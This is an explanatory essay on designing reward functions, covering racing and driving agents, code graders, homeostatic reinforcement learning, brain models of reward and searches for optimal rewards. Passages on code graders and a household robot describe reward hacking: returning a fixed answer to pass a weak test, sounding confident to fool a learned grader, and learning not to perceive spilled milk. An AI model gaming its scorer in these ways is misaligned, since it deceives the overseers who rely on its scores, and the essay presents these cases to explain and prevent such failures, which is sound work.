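The developers had more trouble with collisions, because the game reports every contact between cars but not who was at fault. In racing, human stewards decide fault by applying ambiguous rules and considering a lot of context, such as how the contact affected the cars immediately afterwards. The developers tried several formulas for assigning blame, but each time stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. For the final races, they instead penalised the agent for every collision it was involved in, with an extra penalty for contact that was probably unacceptable. The human team had won the first match in July 2021 by 86 points to 70. The developers then adjusted the rewards again, along with the network and the training opponents, and their agents won the October rematch 104 to 52. The agents still received two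 penalties for excessive contact in the last race.

The simulator can look up whether two cars touched, but no variable in the game records who was at fault, because that is a judgement.

### Scores made to guide people

In *Whence your reward function?*, Hal Daumé (2016) argues that games usually supply frequent, well-defined rewards, and he doubts that real-world rewards are either. Game designers craft scores to make games fun for people, which usually means giving small, frequent rewards that point the player in the right direction. Reinforcement learning works best with this kind of reward. Daumé argues that the same game would be much harder to learn, even from ten billion frames of play, if it gave only a +1 or −1 at the very end. Games also supply more practice than a robot could ever get, which is the usual argument against learning from them. Daumé thinks this is a real issue but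 not the most important one.

Dota 2 fits his description well. The game's designers had already invented gold and experience points and kept count of them for the players, so OpenAI's team could choose weights for ready-made measures of progress. A nurse comforting a patient has no comparable measure.

Go is an exception, because programs learned it even though it gives no points along the way that reliably predict the winner. Self-play probably explains much of this. When a program plays against a copy of itself, one side wins every game, so about half of all attempts succeed from the start, however badly both sides play. The robot arm with its 2% success rate doesn't have this advantage, because its shelf task doesn't get easier when the arm is less skilled.

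Daumé and his colleagues once invented a score for simultaneous interpretation, in which a program translates while the speaker is still talking. Six months later they realised it could be cheated in a very simple way. Their models had never found the trick, which he says disappointed him. A flawed reward can go unnoticed for a long time if the learner is too weak to exploit it.

In a comment under the post, Aravind Rajeswaran objected that most of the difficulty comes from the physics of the task, and only part of it from the lack of a helpful reward. Almost any flailing moves a walking robot somewhere, but an arm doesn't pick up a cup by flailing. Daumé agreed. With a perfect success detector, the real arm would still have a hard learning problem, as the simulated arm does.

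### Rewards for driving

Driving has no built-in score, as a game does, so researchers have to write their own. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully specified its reward function, discount rate, time step and conditions for ending an attempt, so they wrote to the papers' authors.

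One of the tests compares a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would choose the second. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate both returns, and in seven of them the crash had the higher return.

This is an easy mistake to make. Suppose a designer gives 10 points per kilometre and takes away 40 for a crash. On a ten-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 40 = 10 points, and a parked car earns 0. The designer might then raise the penalty to 1,000, so that the parked car comes out well ahead. But a car that crashes once every 100 kilometres now breaks even, because it earns 1,000 points between crashes and loses 1,000 in each. A car that crashes once every 150 kilometres does better than one that stays at home. In general,

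break-even distance between crashes = crash penalty / reward per kilometre

To rule out any car that crashes more than once in 100,000 kilometres, this designer would need a penalty of a million points.

Knox and colleagues calculated such a break-even distance for all nine reward functions. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would earn more reward by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where nobody gets hurt, so its result shouldn't count as a fault. The other eight were written for driving, and they would still reward dangerous driving even if the estimate for drunk teenagers were far off.

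Simulation may have encouraged weak crash penalties. Talpaert and colleagues note that the vast majority of work on deep reinforcement learning for driving uses simulators, and a simulated crash is followed by a reset. The agent loses some reward and starts again, with no damage to a real car or pedestrian. A weak penalty causes no visible harm in simulation, and it may even help, because an agent that drives badly and faces a huge penalty for crashing may correctly learn that it should never move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting from a policy that can already drive fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. In both cases the designer still has to work out the proper value.

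They also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded ways of driving as well as outcomes, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These are reasonable hints for a learner, but not what anyone wants from a trip. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched what it did and adjusted the sum until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues worry that a reward tuned this way suits the algorithm and situations the team tested, with unknown effects elsewhere. But they saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in these papers, and they suspect that trial and error had removed any.

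As with Gran Turismo, trial and error works because a person watches each round and judges the driving, which is the job of a valuation subsystem. The published reward function contains that person's corrections for the situations that came up, but not the ability to recognise bad driving in a new situation. A program can automate the search for better weights, but it too needs some outside measure of good driving.

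### When practice and the real task share a scorer

Some researchers told Mathewson that they study learning algorithms, and that it is sensible to start in isolated settings where the reward is easy to write. Mathewson answers that toy problems "actively delay and distract" from the hard problem of satisfying human preferences in the real world. That seems too harsh. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agents with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, and by Mathewson's own account developers later used the same algorithm to train language models on human rankings, even though they could not reuse the game's reward function, with its gold and towers.

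A better defence is that for some tasks there is nothing to carry over. When a chess program trains against itself, the rule that detects checkmate is the same rule that will decide its games against people. No simulator stands in for the real game, so no one has to build a valuation subsystem when training ends. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go this way, given only the rules.

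Formal mathematics works similarly. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. A proof it accepts during training is as valid as one it accepts afterwards. The same is true of some programming tasks. If a customer needs a program that compresses files and restores them exactly, a test can check for that by compressing a file, restoring it and comparing the result with the original.

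The argument about hidden valuation doesn't apply to tasks like these. Its critics and defenders mostly disagree about how many such tasks there are. In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos contrasts Go, which has defined rules, with a busy street, where a robot car has to deal with unpredictable pedestrians and ambiguous shadows.

An exact scorer can still reward the wrong result if someone specifies the task incorrectly. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose she wants a theorem about all numbers greater than 10 but accidentally types a condition that no number can meet, such as "greater than 10 and less than 5". The statement is then true simply because no number meets the condition, and a proof takes one line. A program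 trained to earn reward from the checker would get full reward for that proof.

Tests for code have the same weakness, and it shows up in very small programs. Developers who train language models to write code call the scoring program a grader. Here is a poor one for a program that is supposed to sort lists:

```
def grade(sort):
    return 1.0 if sort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3] else 0.0
```

If a grader tests a sorting program only on a list whose correct output is [1, 2, 3], a program that ignores its input and always returns [1, 2, 3] gets the full reward. The developer could instead try a thousand random lists and check that each result is in order. A program that always returns an empty list passes that test, since an empty list is never out of order. Also checking that the result contains exactly the items in the input rules out that program. Those two conditions completely define sorting,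 so with enough varied lists the grader comes very close to measuring what the developer wants.

Few requests have a complete definition. Someone who asks for a program that is easy to maintain, or for an explanation that a worried patient can follow, can't write down a set of conditions that fully captures the request. Developers can train a grader on human rankings or use another language model as the grader, but such graders make mistakes. If a language model solves 2% of a set of hard problems, and its grader passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, then 73% of its rewards go to wrong answers. If the grader also tends to pass answers that sound confident, the model can get more reward by sounding confident than by getting better at the problems.

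## How do animals, and machines modelled on them, produce their own rewards?

A rat's nervous system has to work out whether eating was good from what the rat can sense, including signals from inside its body, because no simulator or grader scores its meals. Brains are the only complete valuation subsystems available for study, and several researchers have tried to describe how brains compute reward in enough detail for an engineer to copy.

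### Reward as a fall in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, base reward on homeostasis, the process that keeps quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar close to the levels an animal needs. They call these levels set points and define drive as the distance between the animal's present state and its set points. An outcome's reward is how much it reduces drive.

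In the simplest case, the animal regulates one quantity, its store of food. Suppose the set point is 10 and the drive is the squared distance from 10. An animal at level 4 has a drive of 36. Eating two units of food brings it to level 6, where the drive is 16, so eating produces a reward of 20, the drop in drive.

| Food store before eating | Drive before | Drive after two units of food | Reward |
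|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The food is the same in every row, and only the animal's state differs. An agent with this rule stops eating when it is full, whereas one that earns a fixed score per pellet would need a separate rule to stop.

The published formula covers any number of needs:

D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the present level of the first quantity, s₁ is its set point, and n and m are constants. The squared distance in the table has n = 2 and m = 1, which is just outside the range n > m > 1 that Keramati and Gutkin need to match animal behaviour. Setting n = 4 and m = 2 satisfies their condition and gives the same rewards for a single need, because the square root of a fourth power is a square.

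The two versions differ once the animal has a second need, such as water. With n = 4 and m = 2, the two units of food are worth 20 to the animal at level 4 if it has all the water it needs, 11.5 if it is six units short of water and 5 if it is ten units short. With plain squares, they would be worth 20 in all three cases. Real animals do seem to have needs that compete like this. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger reduced sexual behaviour.

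*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) swaps the roles of n and m in the formula. The 2014 paper mistakenly equates n = m = 1 with ordinary straight-line distance, which is true only for a single need. With several needs, straight-line distance requires n = m = 2.

The formula also makes an agent cautious. At level 4, two guaranteed units of food give a reward of 20, while an even chance of four units or nothing gives an average reward of 16. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, the agent learned to prefer the safer of two places that supplied the same average amount of food.

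Their main theoretical result is that an animal maximising this reward also keeps itself as close as possible to its set points over time. The return, worked out for rewards of this form, shows why:

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

D₀ is the animal's initial drive, which it can no longer change. The rest is the negative of a discounted sum of its future drives, so the return is highest when that sum is lowest.

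This works only if γ is below 1. An animal at level 4 that eats six units at once gets a reward of 36. Another animal at level 4 first starves down to level 1, for a reward of −45, and then eats nine units, for a reward of 81. Without discounting, both animals total 36, even though the second nearly died. At γ = 0.9, the first still gets 36, but the second gets 27.9. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) derives the same reward from a broader class of problems, which makes the choice of formula less arbitrary.

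Because the agent learns to predict, it can also act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Their temperature fell significantly on the first day, but this drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agents also learned to warm themselves in advance, because doing so kept them closer to their set point and so earned more reward.

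### Tasting instead of measuring

An animal's dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food long before digestion changes the body's stores, so this response can't depend on the meal's actual effect. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates that effect from the food's taste and smell and computes the reward from the estimate. This estimate would play the same role as the kitchen robot's success detector.

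Like the robot's camera, this detector makes mistakes. Saccharin tastes like sugar but contains no usable energy. If an animal at level 4 tastes it and expects two units of food, it receives a reward of 20 while its store stays at 4. Food that goes straight into a vein raises the store, but the animal gets no reward because nothing reaches the tongue.

An older experiment with thirsty animals shows the same split. The animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then switched that key off and offered a yellow one, which sent water into the mouth for one group and directly into the stomach for the other. The first group pecked the yellow key until their thirst was gone. The second group never took it up, although each peck would have given them as much water. Keramati and Gutkin accept the implication for their theorem, that seeking reward keeps the body stable only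 as long as the estimates are right on average.

Learning from reward also requires experience, and some experiences are fatal, so an animal needs some reactions that work the first time. Keramati and Gutkin argue that their agent avoids extreme states without having to visit them. It wanders at random at first, but it is punished immediately for each step away from the set point, so it rarely gets far. They simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point, and over 1,500 steps none strayed further than 61 units from it. This result is less reassuring than they suggest, because no state in the simulation kills the agent. If 50 units had been a fatal distance, at least one agent would have died.

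### The learner and its steering

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, places both those reactions and the reward function in what he calls the Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem and consists of rules that the genome specifies. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* distinguishes this from the Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its connections start out more or less random and its early outputs are useless, but it becomes very capable over a lifetime.

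Byrnes compares these rules to the dull parts of tax software, where a line of code attaches a certain form if the customer lives in California. In one of his examples, when an animal is undernourished, the Steering Subsystem produces hunger, begins to reward the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Keramati and Gutkin's formula could be a more exact statement of the part about reward.

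On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex run similar learning algorithms but learn different skills, largely because they receive different rewards. The squirrel's brainstem might reward it for burying nuts in autumn, and the person's might reward high social status. Byrnes calls this version oversimplified.

The Steering Subsystem needs its own senses to do this job. A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird about to strike, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them run from it. This circuit relies on the superior colliculus, a visual system that is separate from the visual cortex and much cruder. It can't use the cortex because, although the cortex may well learn to represent birds during the mouse's life, the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do so. Byrnes thinks an engineer would want both visual systems, because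 one can learn arbitrary patterns and the other provides signals whose meaning is known from the start. Some writers have instead taken the two systems as a sign of clumsy evolution.

### Why the scorer must not learn from its own score

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes imagines a brain in which everything learns from the same signal. After something bad happens, a learning rule adjusts every connection to make that bad signal less likely in similar situations. Ned, a man with this brain, is camping in the outback when he wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him.

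Some of the resulting changes are useful, such as Ned becoming less keen on camping in the outback. But he also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. The learning rule cannot distinguish the useful changes from the others because they all make the bad signal rarer.

The household robot from earlier could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it loses reward whenever its camera shows spilt milk:

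```
facts  = perceive(camera_image)
reward = value_rule(facts)

policy.improve(reward)       # learns to spill less milk
perceive.improve(reward)     # learns not to notice the milk
```

The last line is the mistake. Failing to recognise spilled milk is probably easier to learn than carrying a full glass steadily, so this robot would soon report clean floors even after a spill. The designer should train `perceive` on a different signal, such as how well it predicts the next camera image or how often it agrees with people's labels. The value rule should not learn from the reward, just as a Cart-Pole agent should not be able to change its own twelve-degree limit.

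Byrnes sees this separation throughout the brain. Early sensory processing seems to learn by prediction rather than from reward, and the regions that help compute reward seem to have their own training signals. He describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as more or less locked, with no learning at all, which is probably too strong. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone largely adopts Byrnes's account but notes that these structures keep some ability to rewire throughout life. Some change would do no harm, as long as higher reward doesn't drive it.

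The separation has a familiar drawback: people can fear things they know are safe. Byrnes may know that a narrow footbridge is safe, but his brainstem still produces fear, so he turns back and misses the rest of the walk.

Even the Learning Subsystem may need more than one reward signal. A young bird has to sing well, which suggests rewarding it for good singing. But it needs more practice the worse it sings, which suggests making practice more rewarding when the song is bad. A single signal can't do both. In Byrnes's reading of the songbird research, the part of the brain that controls the notes gets more reward for a better song, while the part that chooses what the bird does gets more reward for practising a poor one.

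### The spider that is out of sight

Innate detectors can respond to food, pain and approaching birds, but not to most of what people care about, such as debts, exam results or a colleague's opinion, because the brain represents these only through learned concepts. The Steering Subsystem has no access to such concepts, and the genome can't specify which pattern of activity in a person's cortex represents "debt".

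Byrnes introduces the problem in *Reward Function Design* by comparing a person who sees a big spider with one who can't see a big spider but has good reason to believe it is nearby. Both situations are dangerous, so both should be punishing. An innate detector in the superior colliculus can pick out a small dark thing that skitters, but no innate detector can pick out the belief that a spider is nearby.

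Ordinary learning can get round this, but only for a while. Seeing a spider and knowing one is hidden nearby have a lot in common, so a learner that dislikes one should also dislike the other. Suppose that seeing the spider gives a reward of −10, and that the person's value estimate for a hidden spider therefore also starts at −10. When the person closes their eyes, the detector stops responding and the actual reward is 0. If the estimate moves halfway towards each new result, it goes to −5, then −2.5, and after five such experiences it is about −0.3, so the person has learned to deal with spiders by closing their eyes.

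The reward itself therefore has to respond to the hidden spider, so that there is a real punishment to learn from. Byrnes calls this generalisation "upstream" of the reward, as opposed to the "downstream" kind that takes place in the value estimates. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes how a brain could achieve it:

1. A spider runs across the floor. The innate detector fires, and the Steering Subsystem responds with a racing heart and a negative reward.
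2. The same reaction turns the person's eyes and attention to the spider. Whatever they were daydreaming about gives way to thoughts of the spider.
3. A small learning circuit, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the Steering Subsystem's reaction. It finds that activity representing "spider" is a good predictor, and those connections grow stronger.
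4. Later someone says, "There's a spider behind you." The concept becomes active and the predictor fires. The Steering Subsystem treats this prediction as grounds for the reaction and issues a real negative reward.

If that second-hand reward is −6, the value estimate for a hidden spider settles at about −6 instead of fading to zero. The second-hand reward should be weaker than the original, since Byrnes writes in a comment under *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that seeing a spider generally causes a stronger reaction than anticipating one.

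The attention in the second step prevents the predictor from learning the wrong association. Without it, someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared would learn to fear her. Byrnes also suggests that the predictor keeps making predictions during a daydream but learns only while the person is attending to what they see. Otherwise, every imagined spider that failed to appear would count as evidence that spiders are harmless.

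The predictor learns from its errors and not from reward, so reward does not train it to ignore spiders, and Ned's problem does not return. But its output helps cause the reaction it predicts, which Byrnes compares to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A mistaken prediction can therefore produce a real punishment when there is no spider. This closely resembles a phobia, and engineers who copy the design should expect the same fault. The cortex also keeps learning, so the activity that represents "spider" may change from one year to the next, and the predictors have to adjust.

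Marblestone calls these circuits Thought Assessors, another of Byrnes's terms, and reports that Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of them. Laughter is one of the better-developed examples. Researchers have found circuits in rats that respond to tickling, and Byrnes thinks their innate trigger is a mild sign of danger in an animal that is otherwise safe. A baby laughs at peekaboo, for example. If a predictor learns which situations set off that reaction, an adult can laugh at a joke even though there is no physical danger.

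Byrnes calls the innate detectors and the predictors "rock-solid in my mind", and says his confidence falls as he moves on to empathy and social status. These are one theorist's ratings of his own theory. He says he doesn't know the details of how the attention mechanism works, and the version he published in May 2026, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, still has "a sketch" in its subtitle. The spider argument doesn't depend on the anatomy, though, because any agent whose reward comes only from fixed detectors will eventually learn that hidden dangers carry no penalty until they appear.

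### Are reward functions the brain's chief asset?

Researchers who build a learning machine have to choose its architecture, its learning rule and the signals that train it. Marblestone believes that AI researchers have largely mastered the first two and neglected the third. They like mathematically simple signals, such as how well a program predicts the next word. He suspects that evolution built up a large collection of specific signals for different parts of the brain and different stages of life, and that this may be a large part of why people learn so much from so little experience.

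In the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone and Dwarkesh Patel discuss an argument from the size of the genome. The human genome is small, and only part of it concerns the brain. That part can't hold much of what an adult knows, but it could easily hold reward functions. The rule that scored the cup on the shelf took one line of code, and a thousand such lines would need very little space.

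Marblestone also draws on counts of cell types. In a 2023 study of the mouse brain, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of cell types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Patel asked why a reward function should need its own type of cell. Marblestone answered that a circuit that works without learning needs neurons that can recognise their intended partners, using different surface proteins. A learning network can use many copies of a few types, with experience determining the rest.

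This evidence fits his claim but does little to prove it. The brainstem also controls breathing, heartbeat and reflexes, and those circuits need precise wiring too, so we can't tell from a count of cell types how many are involved in reward. When Patel asked how much of the genome goes into the Steering Subsystem, Marblestone said he didn't know.

Studies of particular animals give more direct evidence. Marblestone's essay describes dopamine neurons in songbirds that respond to whether a note came out closer to the tutor's song or further from it. The bird compares its singing with its memory of that song, so it must compute this reward internally. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signal and the bird performs the song as it is. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. Brains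 can clearly compute elaborate rewards and send different ones to different places, though this may not explain human intelligence.

Some of Byrnes's own figures point to the importance of the learner. The telencephalon, a region that mostly overlaps with his Learning Subsystem, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. Byrnes concludes that flexible, intelligent behaviour requires a massively enlarged Learning Subsystem. Marblestone can reply that enlarging the cortex takes few genetic changes, and that the enlargement became useful only once social instincts had given our ancestors a reason to watch and copy one another. This is plausible, but Marblestone describes the whole argument as a hunch and says that testing it would take large brain-mapping projects.

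Neuroscientists have reason to be wary of theories that divide the brain into an old part and a clever part. In the 1960s and 1970s, Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised the "triune brain", in which evolution added a mammalian layer and then a rational one on top of a reptile's brain. This theory got the anatomy wrong. It also got the evolutionary history wrong, because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers. Byrnes rejects the theory too, but admits that his own resembles it. The difference is that neither of the two parts in his theory is newer. He thinks that vertebrates had a simple learner and a simple steering system half a billion years ago and that both have grown since. Fruit flies seem to have the same arrangement, with smell signals going both to a learning centre and to a separate region for innate responses.

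Some neuroscientists object more broadly to classifying parts of the brain with terms such as "reward", which psychologists coined long before anyone could trace a circuit. They would rather work out how the circuits evolved and then name them. If they are right, Byrnes's border between the two subsystems may be in the wrong place or may not be sharp. This would matter a great deal to neuroscientists but less to engineers, who can build the separation into a machine whether or not the brain has it.

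### Machines built on these lines

Well before this debate, Gerald Edelman and Jeffrey Krichmar built a series of such machines, which they called "brain-based devices". These were robots controlled by simulations of nervous systems. Darwin VII, described in 2002, had a camera, and a gripper that measured how well a block conducted electricity. The builders treated conductivity as taste and fixed in advance which taste was good and which was bad. Tasting a block activated the robot's value system, a group of simulated neurons that affected how much other connections changed at that moment. After tasting enough blocks, the robot could tell from a block's pattern whether to pick it up or avoid it.

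Darwin VII operated in a real room, with no simulator to supply its rewards. This was possible because its designers chose a world in which one cheap sensor measured everything that mattered. The robot is also a clear example of the built-in value system that Di Paolo and colleagues reject, since a good taste did nothing for it except activate the circuit its builders had labelled good.

Homeostatic agents come closer to answering that criticism, because their rewards depend on something they need. Yoshida and colleagues describe simulated agents that learned to move their whole bodies without being rewarded for movement, unlike the walking robot described earlier, which needed a reward for forward motion. They learned to move because they had to reach food to keep their internal levels near the set points. The review also cites work on a physical robot as evidence that the approach can operate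 outside simulation. This is plausible, since a battery gauge measures charge much more reliably than a camera measures the tidiness of a room. Dulberg and colleagues gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete over the next action, which made the agent more efficient in complex environments.

A more recent example adds a need to agents that already have a task. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulated a team of agents searching for a hidden target without satellite positioning. A "motivational gate" monitors battery level and mission time. As either runs down, the gate adds a growing penalty to the reward, which steers the agents towards more economical routes. A separate module learns which radio signals tend to predict good or bad outcomes. The full system learned faster than standard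 methods, operated more safely and spent less time in areas of high uncertainty. However, Shan and colleagues credit the radio-signal module for the safer exploration and faster learning, and the system combines several new parts, so the results give little evidence about the gate's own effect. The part of the reward that makes the agents look for the target still comes from the designers' definition of the task.

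*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) studies pairs of agents, each of which receives a reward equal to a constant times the fall in its own drive. In one condition, each agent can observe its partner's internal state. The formula implies that observing is not enough to make an agent help. If a full agent feeds a starving partner, its own drive doesn't change, so it gets no reward, even if it can observe the partner's hunger. The agent can learn to help only if a designer couples the two states, so that the partner's drive counts towards its own. If half of the partner's drive counts, for example, a meal that lowers the partner's drive by 20 also lowers the agent's own drive by 10, and the agent is rewarded for that fall.

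Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a more general design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His agent imagines the results of possible actions and picks the sequence with the lowest expected cost, where a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. The cost module has two parts. The first is the intrinsic cost, which corresponds to the reward function and measures the agent's immediate discomfort. It is fixed, and neither learning nor outside interference should be able to change it, because the agent's behaviour could then drift. The second is a trainable critic, which corresponds to the value function and learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

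The design follows the rule that the scorer must not learn from its own score. LeCun also suggests that the fixed part might include discomfort when energy runs low, or comfort when people nearby are happy. Byrnes objected in 2023 that this leaves the hardest part unsolved. Low energy is easy to measure, but "people nearby are happy" is a learned concept, like the hidden spider. A fixed detector for smiling faces would reward the agent for seeing smiles, not for people being happy. The critic can't correct this, because it learns to predict whatever the fixed part computes.

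The learner's intelligence doesn't determine what the fixed part contains either. Byrnes expects any capable agent to need some curiosity, at least early in training, and probably an innate pull towards people and language, because an agent with only curiosity might spend its life studying the shapes of clouds. He doesn't include kindness or guilt among these requirements, and notes that he has known people who understood the world well but seemed to lack the usual social instincts. A developer could just as well install a drive to increase a company's bank balance or to invent a better solar cell. Byrnes also lists a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but says nobody knows how to implement it.

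## Can a reward function be found by search instead of designed by hand?

A developer who doesn't know which drives to install could have a program try thousands of reward functions and keep the one that works best. Singh and colleagues gave this idea an exact definition. The search starts with an agent that has a particular way of learning, a set of environments it might live in, and a fitness function that scores a whole life. For each candidate reward function, the program picks an environment at random, lets the agent learn from that reward until its life ends, and then scores what it did. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average score:

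r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

Here r is a candidate reward function, F is the fitness function, and h is the history of what the agent sensed and did while learning from r. The agent learns only from r and never receives F. The program uses F afterwards to decide which r to keep.

Rewarding fitness directly is one of the candidates, so the optimal reward function can't do worse than that. Only an experiment can show whether it does better.

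### Hungry-Thirsty

The test world is a 6-by-6 grid with walls that divide it into four rooms, with gaps to pass through. At the start of each life, the program puts food in one corner and water in another, and they stay there. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating ends its hunger for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking doesn't add fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink, thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each step.

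A reward function in this experiment consists of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them in lives of 75,000 steps, and judged each one with the learning rate and amount of exploration that suited it best. This function won:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Fed | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most because the agent is rarely fed. The bottom row, oddly, gives more reward for being fed and thirsty than for being fed and not thirsty. But the agent is fed and thirsty only if thirst returns on the step when it eats, and it can't control when thirst returns.

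Fitness in this world doesn't depend directly on thirst, yet the winning function subtracts an extra 0.04 for each step the agent is both hungry and thirsty. Every function that beat the best of those ignoring thirst also penalized it. Fitness peaked with a penalty of 0.04 and fell quickly on either side. Some functions made agents avoid thirst much more of the time, but those agents ate too rarely.

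A penalty for thirst helps because the benefit of drinking comes late and often never comes. Even if the food is only five steps from the water, thirst returns on the way with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An agent with no reward for drinking has to learn from such trips that the drink was worthwhile. With the penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately. A drink keeps thirst away for ten steps on average, which avoids about 0.4 in total penalties, a little less than the reward for one meal.

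The simplest reward, a positive number for being fed and 0 for everything else, did very badly. Singh and colleagues think this is because it contains no negative numbers. The agent's value estimates start close to 0. If ordinary steps give a small negative reward, the estimates for actions the agent has tried fall below 0, so untried actions look better and the agent explores.

Thirst prevents eating in every life, so the search can build that fact into the reward function. But the water can be in a different corner in each life, so each agent has to use its value function to learn where the water is.

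In a second world, Boxes, the food is inside two boxes, and the agent has to open a box and eat at once, or the food escapes. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions there. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The winning function still rewarded opening boxes from the start. Its agents spent the first half of their lives in what looks like play, and could eat as soon as food appeared.

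### Why a limited agent needs a different goal

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute these results to the agent's limits. They simulated a bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. From the worst position, the bird has to plan eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. If it can plan only three steps ahead and is rewarded only for eating, all its options look the same whenever the worm is more than three steps away, so it moves at random.

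The researchers added a reward for doing something the bird hadn't recently done in the same place, and the bird then searched the corridors systematically. The reward made no difference when the bird couldn't plan at all or could plan eight or more steps ahead. At planning depths in between, it helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

A harder version hides the worm until the bird is standing on it, and the bird can't remember which corridors it has just checked. Singh and colleagues report that a bird rewarded only for eating found an average of 1.1 worms in a life of 10,000 steps, while one that moved at random found 60.5. The bird rewarded for eating got stuck because it kept expecting food where it had once found some. With the best reward function, the bird found 408.7 worms. That function weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating,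 although fitness depended only on the number of worms.

Sorg and colleagues expect an agent without limits to gain nothing from a separate goal, because it would work out for itself that it needs to drink or explore. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who hold that people with a perfect understanding of the world would do best to want only descendants. People lack that understanding, so they benefit from enjoying food and sex as well.

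Reward shaping was an existing way to add hints to a reward without changing which policy is best. Singh and colleagues argue that it isn't enough here. Adding a shaping reward has the same effect as starting the agent with different value estimates, which learning eventually erases. In Boxes, the hint might fade before the agent got any food. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same is also of little use to an agent that can't find that policy.

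### Experts write rewards for the same world

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 expert practitioners a version of Hungry-Thirsty, a toy world, with attempts of 200 steps. Each expert chose a learning algorithm, its settings and the four numbers that made up the reward function, and tried to train an agent that would be fed as often as possible. Of the experts, 53% wrote a reward function that didn't encode the task, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would have behaved very differently from what they intended.

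The experts tended to use the numbers to rate how good each situation was, whereas a learning agent adds them up over time. Suppose an expert gives −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being fed. Each rating seems sensible. Now put the food five steps from the water and compare two agents. One stays at the water and keeps drinking. The other sets off for the food after each drink, eats until thirst returns, and goes back, turning round early if thirst returns on the way. These long-run averages per step are a calculation, not results from the study:

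| Agent | Fitness | Reward from the function that won the search | Reward from the expert's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the water | 0 | −0.01 | 0.36 |
| Travels between water and food | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

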